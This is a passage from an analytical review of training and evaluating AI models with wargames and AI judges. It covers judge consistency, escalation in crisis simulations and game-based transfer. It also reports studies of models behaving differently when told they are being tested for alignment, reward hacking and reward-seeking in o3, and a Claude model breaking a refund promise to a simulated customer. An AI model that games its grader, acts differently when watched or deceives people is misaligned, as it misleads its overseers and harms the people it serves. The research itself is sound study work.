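| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

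Epstein expected a judge that starts from a rulebook to vary less, so the interesting result is the size of the gap. The judges also weren't simply copying the rulebook. Under semi-rigid rules, Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 93% of its rulings and Opus in only 16%, yet Opus was more consistent.

Replacing one judge with the other, a model from a different company, changed 7.7% of outcomes under semi-rigid rules and 17.5% under free judgment. Both figures are only about three percentage points higher than the share of outcomes that would change if the same judge were asked twice, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

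Epstein also tried a panel of four models, adding DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. The rulebook had passed 271 of the 378 actions, and the panel passed 279. The pass rate therefore rose only from 72% to 74%, but the panel had changed 40 outcomes. It turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, which mostly cancelled out in the total. The same thing happened with the single judges, to varying degrees:

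| Referee | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Change in total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of four | 24 | 16 | +8 |
| Opus, free | 28 | 19 | +9 |
| Gemini, free | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| Opus, semi-rigid | 3 | 16 | −13 |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | 13 | 5 | +8 |

These changes matter in training because a model learns from the reward for each attempt. Suppose one referee rules that sending the brigade succeeded and calling the mediator failed, and another rules the opposite. Both record one success in two attempts, but training on the first referee's rulings would make the model more likely to send brigades, and training on the second's would make it more likely to call mediators.

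A few rulings can also decide the result of a whole game. One of the exercise's published findings, that the next generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, depended on just 15 rulings across the nine games. The finding held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number changed whenever Epstein re-ran a judge. Another finding, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every referee's first run, and one re-run reduced the number to eight. If a border game's score depends mainly on whether the mediator answers the telephone, its reward will be fragile in the same way as the first finding.

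The panel gave no useful warning of which rulings were in doubt. The spread of its members' estimates had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the panel changed the rulebook's outcome. Members could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

The experiment can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no answer key and no human referees ruled on the same actions. It covers only one scenario, and its scripted players could not react to a changed ruling. The judges saw less of the game than a human umpire would. Epstein never re-ran the panel, so some of its 40 changes may be random variation. He founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy whose exercise platform he tested, and acknowledges it could profit if more people adopt these methods.

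### Models that grade other models

Developers also use AI judges outside wargames to grade long work that no script can check, such as research reports. Epstein compares rigid adjudication to a fixed scoring formula, semi-rigid adjudication to a list of criteria that the judge may adjust, and free adjudication to an overall grade. He thinks the usual arrangement, in which a judge reads criteria and chooses a score, is closest to free adjudication. If he is right, that is a reason to expect inconsistent grades, but he has not yet repeated the experiment on ordinary graded work.

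Other research from 2026 that Epstein reviews also finds problems with AI judges. LongJudgeBench tested them on answers averaging more than 9,000 tokens (several thousand words) and found that the judges' reliability varied by type of task. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers and showed that the same verdicts can produce very different agreement figures, depending on how researchers count ties and refusals to answer. RoPoLL showed that one faulty judge can pull a panel's average far from the right answer, and recommended a form of median instead.

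Taking the median of the judges' scores helps when one judge is wrong, but not when most of them are. Epstein describes a question about Australian clinical policy that eight AI systems answered incorrectly. A model checking the answer key agreed with them rather than with the policy document. PReMISE, another paper he reviews, warns that judges can agree closely and still be easy to exploit.

Epstein's rigid rule is consistent, but a player could easily exploit it. A team that claimed a 95% chance of success and listed three reasons in favour and none against would get a target of 2 and a bonus of 3, so it would fail only on a roll of 1, which fails regardless of the bonus. A model trained on those rewards could learn to make the same case for every move, however foolish.

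Developers can limit a judge's influence by using a program to score whatever a program can check. In the border game, a program could record whether the government kept its promise to the mediator, while the judge decided how the neighbour reacted. If the judge controls 15% of the points, changing the judge can move the total by at most 15 percentage points. But long-term effects are the hardest for a program to check, so in a game about long-horizon decisions the judge would probably control much of the score.

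### A consistent mistake about delayed effects

Suppose sending a brigade secures the disputed district 90% of the time, while calling the mediator secures it 70% of the time. Within three years, the neighbour signs a defence pact in 60% of cases after a brigade and 20% after mediation. The government earns 10 points for securing the district and loses 10 if the neighbour signs the pact. On average, sending the brigade earns 3 points (9 − 6) and mediation earns 5 (7 − 2), so mediation is better.

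One referee is consistent but believes that troop movements don't affect alliances, so she gives the pact a 20% chance whatever the government does. Another knows the true chances but carelessly reverses 15% of his rulings on the pact at random.

| Source of the score | Average for the brigade | Average for mediation |
|---|---|---|
| True chances | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Consistent referee with the wrong belief | 7.0 | 5.0 |
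| Careless referee who knows the true chances | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The careless referee's errors shrink the difference, but playing more games can compensate. If the rulings on the district and the pact are independent, his average scores favour mediation about 82% of the time after 100 games of each choice, and almost always after 1,000. The consistent referee's scores favour the brigade more than 99% of the time after 100 games, and further games make this wrong result even more likely. If she also refereed a machine-run version of the game, her belief could have the same effect on the choice between peace and war. Matlin worries that adjudication could lead to escalation in this way.

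Epstein's re-run test would favour the wrong referee here. With the dice held fixed, the consistent referee would repeat her ruling on every pact, while the careless one would change about a quarter of his, which is the chance that exactly one of his two rulings on a pact is wrong (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). A reward model trained on the consistent referee's rulings could also predict her rulings in new games very accurately, because it would have learned her mistake.

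To find the mistake, the developer would have to compare her belief with evidence from outside the game, such as how often real states signed defence pacts after a neighbour sent troops to a disputed border. That comparison could still mislead her, because governments tend to send troops in the more dangerous disputes, where the other side might have looked for allies anyway.

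## How AI models play crisis games compared with experts

A game's referee can be consistently wrong, so a developer might ignore the score and compare the model's moves with those of experienced officials in the same game. This would help only if agreeing with the officials were a sign of good judgment and the model's own play were fairly stable. If a small change in the briefing switches the model's advice from cautious to aggressive, its behaviour in any single version of the game is a poor guide to what it will advise next.

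### A confrontation near Taiwan

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same crisis game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. The models are now several generations out of date, so the study's method is more useful today than its results.

The teams advised the American president as an aircraft carrier and its escorts faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president wanted, in order of importance, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, each team recommended a response and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, each team learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and that a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's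 training and whether China then tried to escalate, which made eight versions of the game.

In the AI games, a single model wrote a discussion among all six members of a team and then gave the team's decision. The researchers ran 80 games with each model and compared how often humans and models chose each of 21 possible actions.

| Players | Actions with no significant difference from the experts | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first one |
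|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three models, matched the experts on the most actions. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire at the Chinese vessels. Counting every action equally can therefore overstate how closely a model matches experts when it agrees with them on many minor actions but differs on one that could start a war.

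The models were also bad at playing particular people. When the researchers described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when told to argue, and the researchers call their discussions a "farcical harmony". A developer who used a model to play the neighbour's cabinet in the border game would get much the same decisions whoever was in the cabinet. Newer models may do better, and repeating the pacifist test is an easy way to find out.

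### How precisely 48 teams can set a standard

Suppose half of the 48 expert teams choose to hold fire. The margin of error on that share, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share and *n* is the number of teams. With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 48, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so the true share among experts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

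A developer would usually want to know what experts do in a specific situation, such as when the weapon is accurate, the crew is badly trained and China is escalating. Dividing 48 teams evenly among eight versions of the game leaves only six teams for each.

| Expert teams | Margin of error on a 50% share |
|---|---|
| 6 (one version of this game) | 40 points |
| 48 (the whole game) | 14 points |
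| 115 (the International Crisis Wargame) | 9 points |
| 385 | 5 points |

With six teams, the range is 10% to 90%. The formula is only approximate for so few teams, but an exact calculation gives a range almost as wide, 12% to 88%. To get within five points in all eight versions, researchers would need 3,080 teams, or nearly 14,000 experts at this game's average of about four and a half players per team.

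Small samples also make models look more like experts than they are. A "match" in the table means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a model could choose a common action up to about 18 percentage points more often than the experts did and still count as matching them. GPT-3.5's 16 matches are therefore partly due to the small number of experts who played.

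### Agreement with experts is not correctness

Lamparth and colleagues designed the game so that no action, including doing nothing, was best, so even perfectly measured expert choices can't show which action is correct. If 60% of experts held fire and 40% didn't, nothing in the game would make holding fire the better choice. A developer who turned the majority's choice into a comparison label would be training the model to side with the larger group.

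Expert play is a better standard for predicting what officials will do, as with the human anchor in Diplomacy. Developers can also use it to spot strange moves. If none of 48 teams chose an option, probably fewer than about 6% of such experts would choose it, and a developer might ask a few of them why. Some of these options could still be good.

Another approach is to check play against fixed rules instead of a poll of experts. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall accepted that strategic decisions seldom have a single right answer, so he measured how often models broke the laws of war by attacking civilian targets. In 90 simulated crises, Meta's Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per game and Google's Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. A developer can label those strikes as wrong without knowing what most experts would have done. However, this standard can't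 rank lawful options, and most of the hard decisions in the border crisis are choices among them.

### Attempts to train on wargame records

Training a model on expert wargames and then testing it on real decisions would show directly how valuable such records are, but documented attempts are hard to find. In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) write that they trained a wargaming model on 2,847 complete transcripts, and that a companion planning model beat human-written plans 62% of the time. They withhold the training data and the models, so outsiders can't check either claim. The paper came out in January 2026 but lists a version of the planning model from the last quarter of that year. It also describes training on two trillion tokens (pieces of text) from a collection of only two billion, which would mean going through every document about a thousand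 times. The reported results are not usable evidence that training on wargames works.

A more modest use of records is to let a model read them. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, an analyst describes giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and insights from wargames before using it to explore possible conflicts. The material informs the model's answers in that session but doesn't train it, and the analyst's stated aim is to explore conflicts, not to predict them.

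### Deadlines in a nuclear crisis

Models' play can change abruptly. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score sometimes rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in these jumps. Averages can hide such behaviour. Nuclear strikes made up only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in games that began without a conflict, but the nations took so many actions that this came to about 1.2 strikes per game.

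Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found a more specific kind of instability in later models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline and others did not. These are the models' wins against one another, leaving out the three games in which a model played its own copy:

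| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond nuclear posturing in games without a deadline, but it used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some still did just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

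These percentages come from very few games. Randomly dividing Claude's eight wins and four losses between games with and without deadlines would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, and the figure for GPT-5.2 is the same. The two results are also not independent, because both reversals come largely from the six games the models played against each other. Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused some of the change. Human players also tend to attack on a known last turn, so the effect may not be unique to AI.

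A win in these games is also weak evidence of good judgment. Under Payne's rules, the side that chooses the more escalatory action generally gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead wins the game. GPT-5.2 therefore lost territory under the scoring formula because it showed restraint. A developer who used the win rate to choose an adviser would reject the cautious version of GPT-5.2, although a real adversary might have responded to its caution by calming down.

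The record of moves can also differ from what a model chose. GPT-5.2 chose neither of the two all-out nuclear attacks recorded as its moves. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of battlefield nuclear strikes in the other, and a rule that simulates accidents escalated both to all-out nuclear war. A model trained to imitate the recorded moves would learn to make a more extreme choice than GPT-5.2 made.

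### One sentence about a test

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used a much simpler task and far more data. Each of 20 recent models played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as either low or high. Every model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with one sentence added at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

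That sentence cut the average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. The smallest fall was about 5 points, and the largest was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, from 26.83 to nearly zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. Chupilkin found no clear increase in the relative weight of civilian deaths. Most of the change came from the models giving less weight to success and domestic support.

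A change like this can reverse a comparison label. Suppose one war plan is likely to succeed but would kill many civilians, and another is unlikely to succeed but would kill few. Without the added sentence, a high chance of success raises a plan's rating by 1.14 standard deviations on average and high civilian casualties lower it by 0.81, so the models rate the first plan higher. With the sentence, the figures are 0.79 and 0.88, so the models rate the second plan very slightly higher. That difference is too small to be sure of, but the models no longer rate the first plan clearly higher.

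The experiment doesn't show that any model was hiding its real views, and Chupilkin doesn't claim it does. It also doesn't measure evaluation awareness directly, because the models didn't have to recognise the test themselves. They may have interpreted the sentence as an instruction to answer according to human values. Chupilkin could distinguish between these possibilities by telling some models to follow human values without mentioning a test, and telling others about a test of something unrelated, such as arithmetic.

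Recognising that a situation is only a game might have the opposite effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model might therefore be gentler than usual when it thinks someone is testing its values and bolder when it thinks nothing is at stake, and a crisis simulation could give it both impressions at once.

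### Why models escalate

Panda and Reddie offer one of several proposed explanations for escalation in these games, which is that models learn from writing that contains many more nuclear threats than ways of backing down. Rivera and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024, and one of their results supports it. A version of GPT-4 trained on text, without further training on human preferences, chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions, while the ordinary GPT-4 chose none. But that version also followed instructions poorly, and a model that picked actions almost at random would order some nuclear strikes too.

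League and Dawson give another example of how training text can influence play. In their Napoleonic games, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reciting history instead of responding to the situation. Training text can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 had learned from the same text whether or not its scenario had a deadline.

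Payne thinks that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He offers this hypothesis mainly to explain restraint, although Panda and Reddie say it explains why models are too ready to escalate. Payne can't test the hypothesis without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

League and Dawson suspect that the goals designers set lead to escalation, since in their few runs nuclear weapons were used only when one side had orders to settle the dispute on its terms. The Taiwan game provides some earlier support. Lamparth and colleagues ran it with and without the president's three priorities, and GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often with them, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. Payne's scenarios also put pressure on the models to act, and Claude justified several attacks by citing a warning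 in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

Menus of options may also encourage models to escalate. Listing a nuclear strike can make it seem a normal thing to consider, whereas a model that writes its own moves has to think of a strike itself. Payne used a menu, unlike League and Dawson. But his menu also had eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games, so listing an option is not enough to make a model choose it.

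Evaluation awareness could explain why a model looks safe in a test and behaves differently elsewhere. It doesn't easily explain the escalation that Rivera and colleagues saw. They told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and never mentioned a simulation, although the models may still have treated the scenario as one.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

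Most of these studies changed several things at once. To separate the effects of goals and menus, League and Dawson propose testing a single fixed version of a model in one scenario, changing only whether the model has an assigned goal and whether it chooses from a menu. They estimate that a few hundred runs across the four resulting versions of the game would be enough.

Suppose researchers play each version 100 times. To measure the effect of an assigned goal, they can compare the 200 games that have one with the 200 that don't. If about half the games end in nuclear use, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. An effect as large as the one League and Dawson saw would be easy to detect.

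In half of the games, the researchers could also tell the model that someone is testing its values. This would create eight versions with 50 games each, but every comparison would still be between 200 games and the other 200, so testing this explanation would need no extra games. To test the effect of training text, they would have to change the model itself. They could train one copy of an open model on additional writing about ending wars and accepting defeat, and another on the same amount of unrelated writing, then have both play the same games.

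| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Extra writing about ending wars | The copy trained on it escalates less, whatever the goal or menu |
| Goals | An assigned goal, or none | Escalation rises when the player has a goal to win |
| Menus | A list of options, or free moves | Escalation rises when the player chooses from a list |
| Evaluation awareness | A sentence about a test, or none | Escalation falls when the prompt mentions a test |

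Several of the explanations may be right, and the effect of one factor may depend on another. For example, an order to win might be dangerous mainly when a nuclear strike is an available option. Measuring such a combination as precisely as the effect of the goal alone would require about four times as many games, or 1,600 instead of 400. An AI model can play that many, but finding enough experts to play the same versions would be far harder.

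## What a model learns when a game score is its reward

An AI model can play a game thousands of times without experts or referees if the rules alone settle who won. Developers who train models on such games hope for transfer, which means that training on one task improves performance on another. Here the other task would be something like advising the government in the border crisis. Researchers have mostly tested for transfer with mathematics problems and other games, because those are easy to score.

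### From noughts and crosses to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One model plays both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. On each turn the model reads the state of the game and its role, writes out its reasoning and gives a move. At the end the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then makes what the model wrote as the winner more likely and what it wrote as the loser less likely.

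Some roles in a game are easier than others, so the researchers subtract the average result for a role in that game from each result in that role. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages 0.3, a win for the first player counts as 0.7 instead of 1, and a loss as −1.3 instead of −1. Without this correction, one model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the model did worse on reasoning tests.

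Liu and colleagues used eight tests, six in mathematics and two in broader knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Average before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
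| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

This is transfer, since the games contained no mathematics problems. The researchers used another model to look for habits of reasoning that might explain it. Working through cases one at a time appeared in 72% of games late in training and in 71% of mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

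The three "base" models, which had learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, made the large gains. The other two models gained 2 points or less, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give a usable answer at all. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its noughts-and-crosses games against a Gemini model, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%. After self-play, its average win rate across six games was 59.5%, but a standard instruction-following model averaged 57.6% without self-play.

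A win also doesn't show which parts of the reasoning would be useful elsewhere. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in the same three games. One grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning would apply outside the game. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens as play goes on. The training signal is then

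(game result − average for the role) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A win worth 0.7 counts as 0.9 if both grades are perfect. If the reasoning was specific to the game and deteriorated, the same win counts as −0.2, so training discourages it. An odd side effect of the formula is that a player who loses takes the full penalty after reasoning in general terms, but no penalty after relying on tricks of the game.

Feng and colleagues report that a Qwen model trained this way solved six of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, up from three. Their method, Stratagem, also beat their own re-run of SPIRAL on most tests. But Liu and colleagues had reported much better results for SPIRAL with the same starting model, with higher scores than Stratagem's on six of the eight tests both teams used. The teams may have run the tests differently, so it is unclear how much the grading helped. The grading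 also brings back a judge's opinion, which self-play was supposed to make unnecessary.

Transfer was weaker in a longer game. In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images to play Super Mario Land, which takes more than 100 turns per attempt. They first trained it on about 5,000 frames from videos of the game, with answers written by a stronger model. The model then played the game, and its reward on each turn was the distance Mario moved right. Its average progress on the five training levels rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible total of about 2,316.

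On a different game, Super Mario Bros., the trained model got 23% further than the untrained one. Its scores on three general tests hardly changed. One rose from 69.0% to 70.8%, one fell from 54.6% to 53.5%, and one stayed at 71.1%. Shi and colleagues reasonably present these scores as evidence that the model kept its other abilities, but the scores also show that tens of millions of turns of Mario taught it little that was useful outside such games.

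A hundred turns is a long horizon only in its number of steps, because the model still received feedback after each turn on whether it had moved forward. A border adviser rewarded every day for the territory it held would learn just as quickly, but it would collect years of rewards before the neighbour signed its defence pact.

None of these experiments tested a decision like the one about the brigade. Their most relevant finding is that a model can learn to work through possibilities carefully by playing simple games. A border adviser needs that habit, but it also needs information about how neighbouring governments react to brigades, which noughts and crosses doesn't contain.

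### Practising on simulated judges

A developer could add that information by putting realistic people into the game. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this with trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model they trained played the prosecution and presented evidence over three rounds. GPT-5-mini played the court, following an equation for how the court should change its mind.

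One such equation, from the economist David Grether, is

odds of guilt after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it is if the defendant is guilty than if the defendant is innocent. With even odds beforehand and evidence of strength 3, a court that reasons correctly (α and β both 1) ends up 75% sure of guilt. A court that overreacts to the evidence (β at 2) ends up 90% sure, and one that underreacts (β at 0.5) ends up 63% sure. Other equations described courts that stick to their first impression or prefer a coherent story.

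The researchers trained some prosecutors only against courts that reasoned correctly and others against a mixture of courts. When tested against a mixture, a Llama model trained only against correct reasoners raised the court's confidence in guilt from 50% to about 91%, while one trained against a mixture raised it to about 96%. The researchers also tested prosecutors against courts with settings estimated from the verdicts in 446 historical sessions. In those tests, mixed training helped two of the three models by a wide margin and slightly hurt the third.

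No human served as a judge, so the realism of the courts depends on the equations. For five of seven models, an equation fitted to a session's verdicts matched those verdicts better than a description of the judge's personality did. However, Cheng and colleagues tested the equation on the same sessions they had used to fit it, which makes it look better than it would on new cases.

The reward matters more than the simulation's realism for training good judgment. The prosecutor earned its reward by making the court more certain of guilt, whether or not the defendant was guilty. More lifelike courts made the models better at persuading different kinds of people, but nothing in the training made them better at finding out what had happened. A border adviser rewarded for convincing the cabinet would have the same problem. Liang and colleagues tried to avoid it in their shopping experiments by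 asking for ratings after the outcome.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop is one of the few tasks that language models have done both in a simulation and in reality. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock. The one person who tried the task finished with about $840.

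Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. In about a month the shop's worth fell from around $1,000 to under $800. Simulated profit was a poor guide here, partly because the customers in Vending-Bench could not try to persuade the model. The simulation calculated sales from things like price, season and weather. The office staff talked the model into giving discounts and stocking metal cubes, which it sold at a loss.

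In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking costs and stock, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Newer models were also making more money in the simulation by then. This fits with simulated profit partly measuring general ability, but the tools changed along with the models, so the shop's recovery doesn't show how well the simulation predicted real results.

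Models may also treat simulated customers differently from real ones. In early 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, promised a simulated customer a refund and then chose not to pay it. The model might have suspected that the customer wasn't real, or it might have been following the instruction literally. These explanations imply different behaviour in a real shop, and we can't tell from this incident alone which is correct.

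A better test would have five models each run both the simulation and a real shop with the same tools and instructions. If all five finished in the same order in both, that would be good evidence that the simulation predicts how models rank in real shops, since a perfect match has only a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance. Nobody could run the equivalent test for border crises.

### Picking the best of 100 plans

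Suppose a border game is a fairly good guide, with scores that correlate at 0.3 with how good plans really are. The higher-scoring of two plans would then be the better one about 60% of the time. A developer has a model write 100 plans, plays them all in the game and keeps the one with the highest score.

If scores and real values are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, a plan that scores *s* standard deviations above average is, on average, 0.3 × *s* standard deviations better than average in reality. The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan's expected real advantage is only 0.3 × 2.5, or about 0.75 standard deviations. The rest of its lead comes from luck or from qualities that raise the score but not the real value. The winner also has about a 22% chance of being worse in reality than the average plan.

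The developer still gains something, and would gain more by comparing more plans. But this assumes that extreme errors are as rare as a bell curve implies. If huge errors are much more common than that (the errors have "heavy tails") but real values stay close to a bell curve, the highest score in a very large group almost always belongs to a plan with a huge error. Comparing more plans then eventually makes the top-scoring plan's expected real value fall back towards the average.

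The result is worse when the plans the game overrates most are also bad plans. Imagine that the border game awards a diplomacy point for every call to the mediator, without limit. One plan in 1,000 is to call the mediator every minute, and it outscores any ordinary plan. In reality the mediator would stop answering, and the plan would be 2 standard deviations worse than average.

| Plans compared | Highest ordinary score | Real value of winner, no loophole | Real value of winner, with loophole |
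|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.97 | −0.91 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.16 | −2.00 |

With 100 plans, there is about a 10% chance that one of them uses the loophole, so the developer loses some of the benefit but may not notice anything wrong. With 1,000 plans, the chance is 63%, and choosing the highest-scoring plan is worse than choosing at random.

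Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection. Once a model finds the loophole, training makes the model more likely to use it again, so a trick that first appeared in one plan in 1,000 can end up in nearly all of them. A penalty for departing from human play, like the one Cicero used, slows this down if the human players rarely used the trick.

### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, from December 2016, describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

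The score was accurate under the rules of CoastRunners, and the researchers could see the problem by watching the boat. But in the border game, a model that exploited a mistake in the rules could seem to be good at winning border disputes.

A model can also take advantage of weaknesses in its opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed Gemini opponent instead of itself, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off below those from self-play. They conclude that it had learned to exploit patterns in Gemini's play. They also point out that the self-play model's win rate stayed near 50%, but this is weak evidence, because its opponent was a recent copy of itself and would be about equally strong whether or not the model was learning. The difference in reasoning scores is better evidence for their conclusion, and it is a reason for a border adviser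 not to practise against a single simulated neighbour.

### Learning what the grader wants

Unlike the boat, a language model can know that it is being scored and act on that knowledge. In the post *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), a researcher at the safety lab Apollo Research, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking is taking actions that score well but that the designers didn't intend, as the boat did. Reward-seeking is working out what would score well and acting on that. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, then decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking.

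Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards good work, a model trying to please the grader behaves identically to one trying to do the task well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

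They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. These are the shares that broke it:

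| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The late version still kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so it was not simply less honest.

Højmark and colleagues put these claims into training documents because a model that reads them in a prompt may infer that it is being tested and change its behaviour. The models in Chupilkin's experiment changed theirs when a sentence mentioned a test. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether longer training had just made o3 more responsive to documents in general. Across 14 programming evaluations, versions from late in training sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents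 set two parties other than the grader against each other, the effect changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that training increased the influence of the grader's opinion in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

Reward-seeking doesn't appear in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or on how its developers trained it. Researchers would need to compare more models to find out which.

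### What varied games would select for

People who want to teach judgment through games often recommend using many different ones, so that models aren't rewarded for tricks that work in only one. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the model trained on all three games did better on average than those trained on one. But using more games doesn't discourage a model from producing whatever the grader scores highly, because that is rewarded in every game.

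*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how such a habit could spread by using the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits under natural selection. Roughly, a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with reward. If a share *p* of attempts has the trait and those attempts earn *d* more on average, the covariance is

*p*(1 − *p*) × *d*

If a model tries to guess the referee's preferences in 20% of its border games, and those games score 0.1 higher than the rest, the covariance between guessing and score is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.016, so guessing becomes more common. If the model never guesses, the covariance is zero and guessing can't become more common, however much it would raise the score.

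Training can make a trait more common even when the trait is only correlated with what earns the reward. In a small simulated example, the researchers rewarded actions only for their quality and gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality. Training made the trait more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If the players who win the border game happen to write in a confident tone, a model could become more confident without becoming any better at border disputes.

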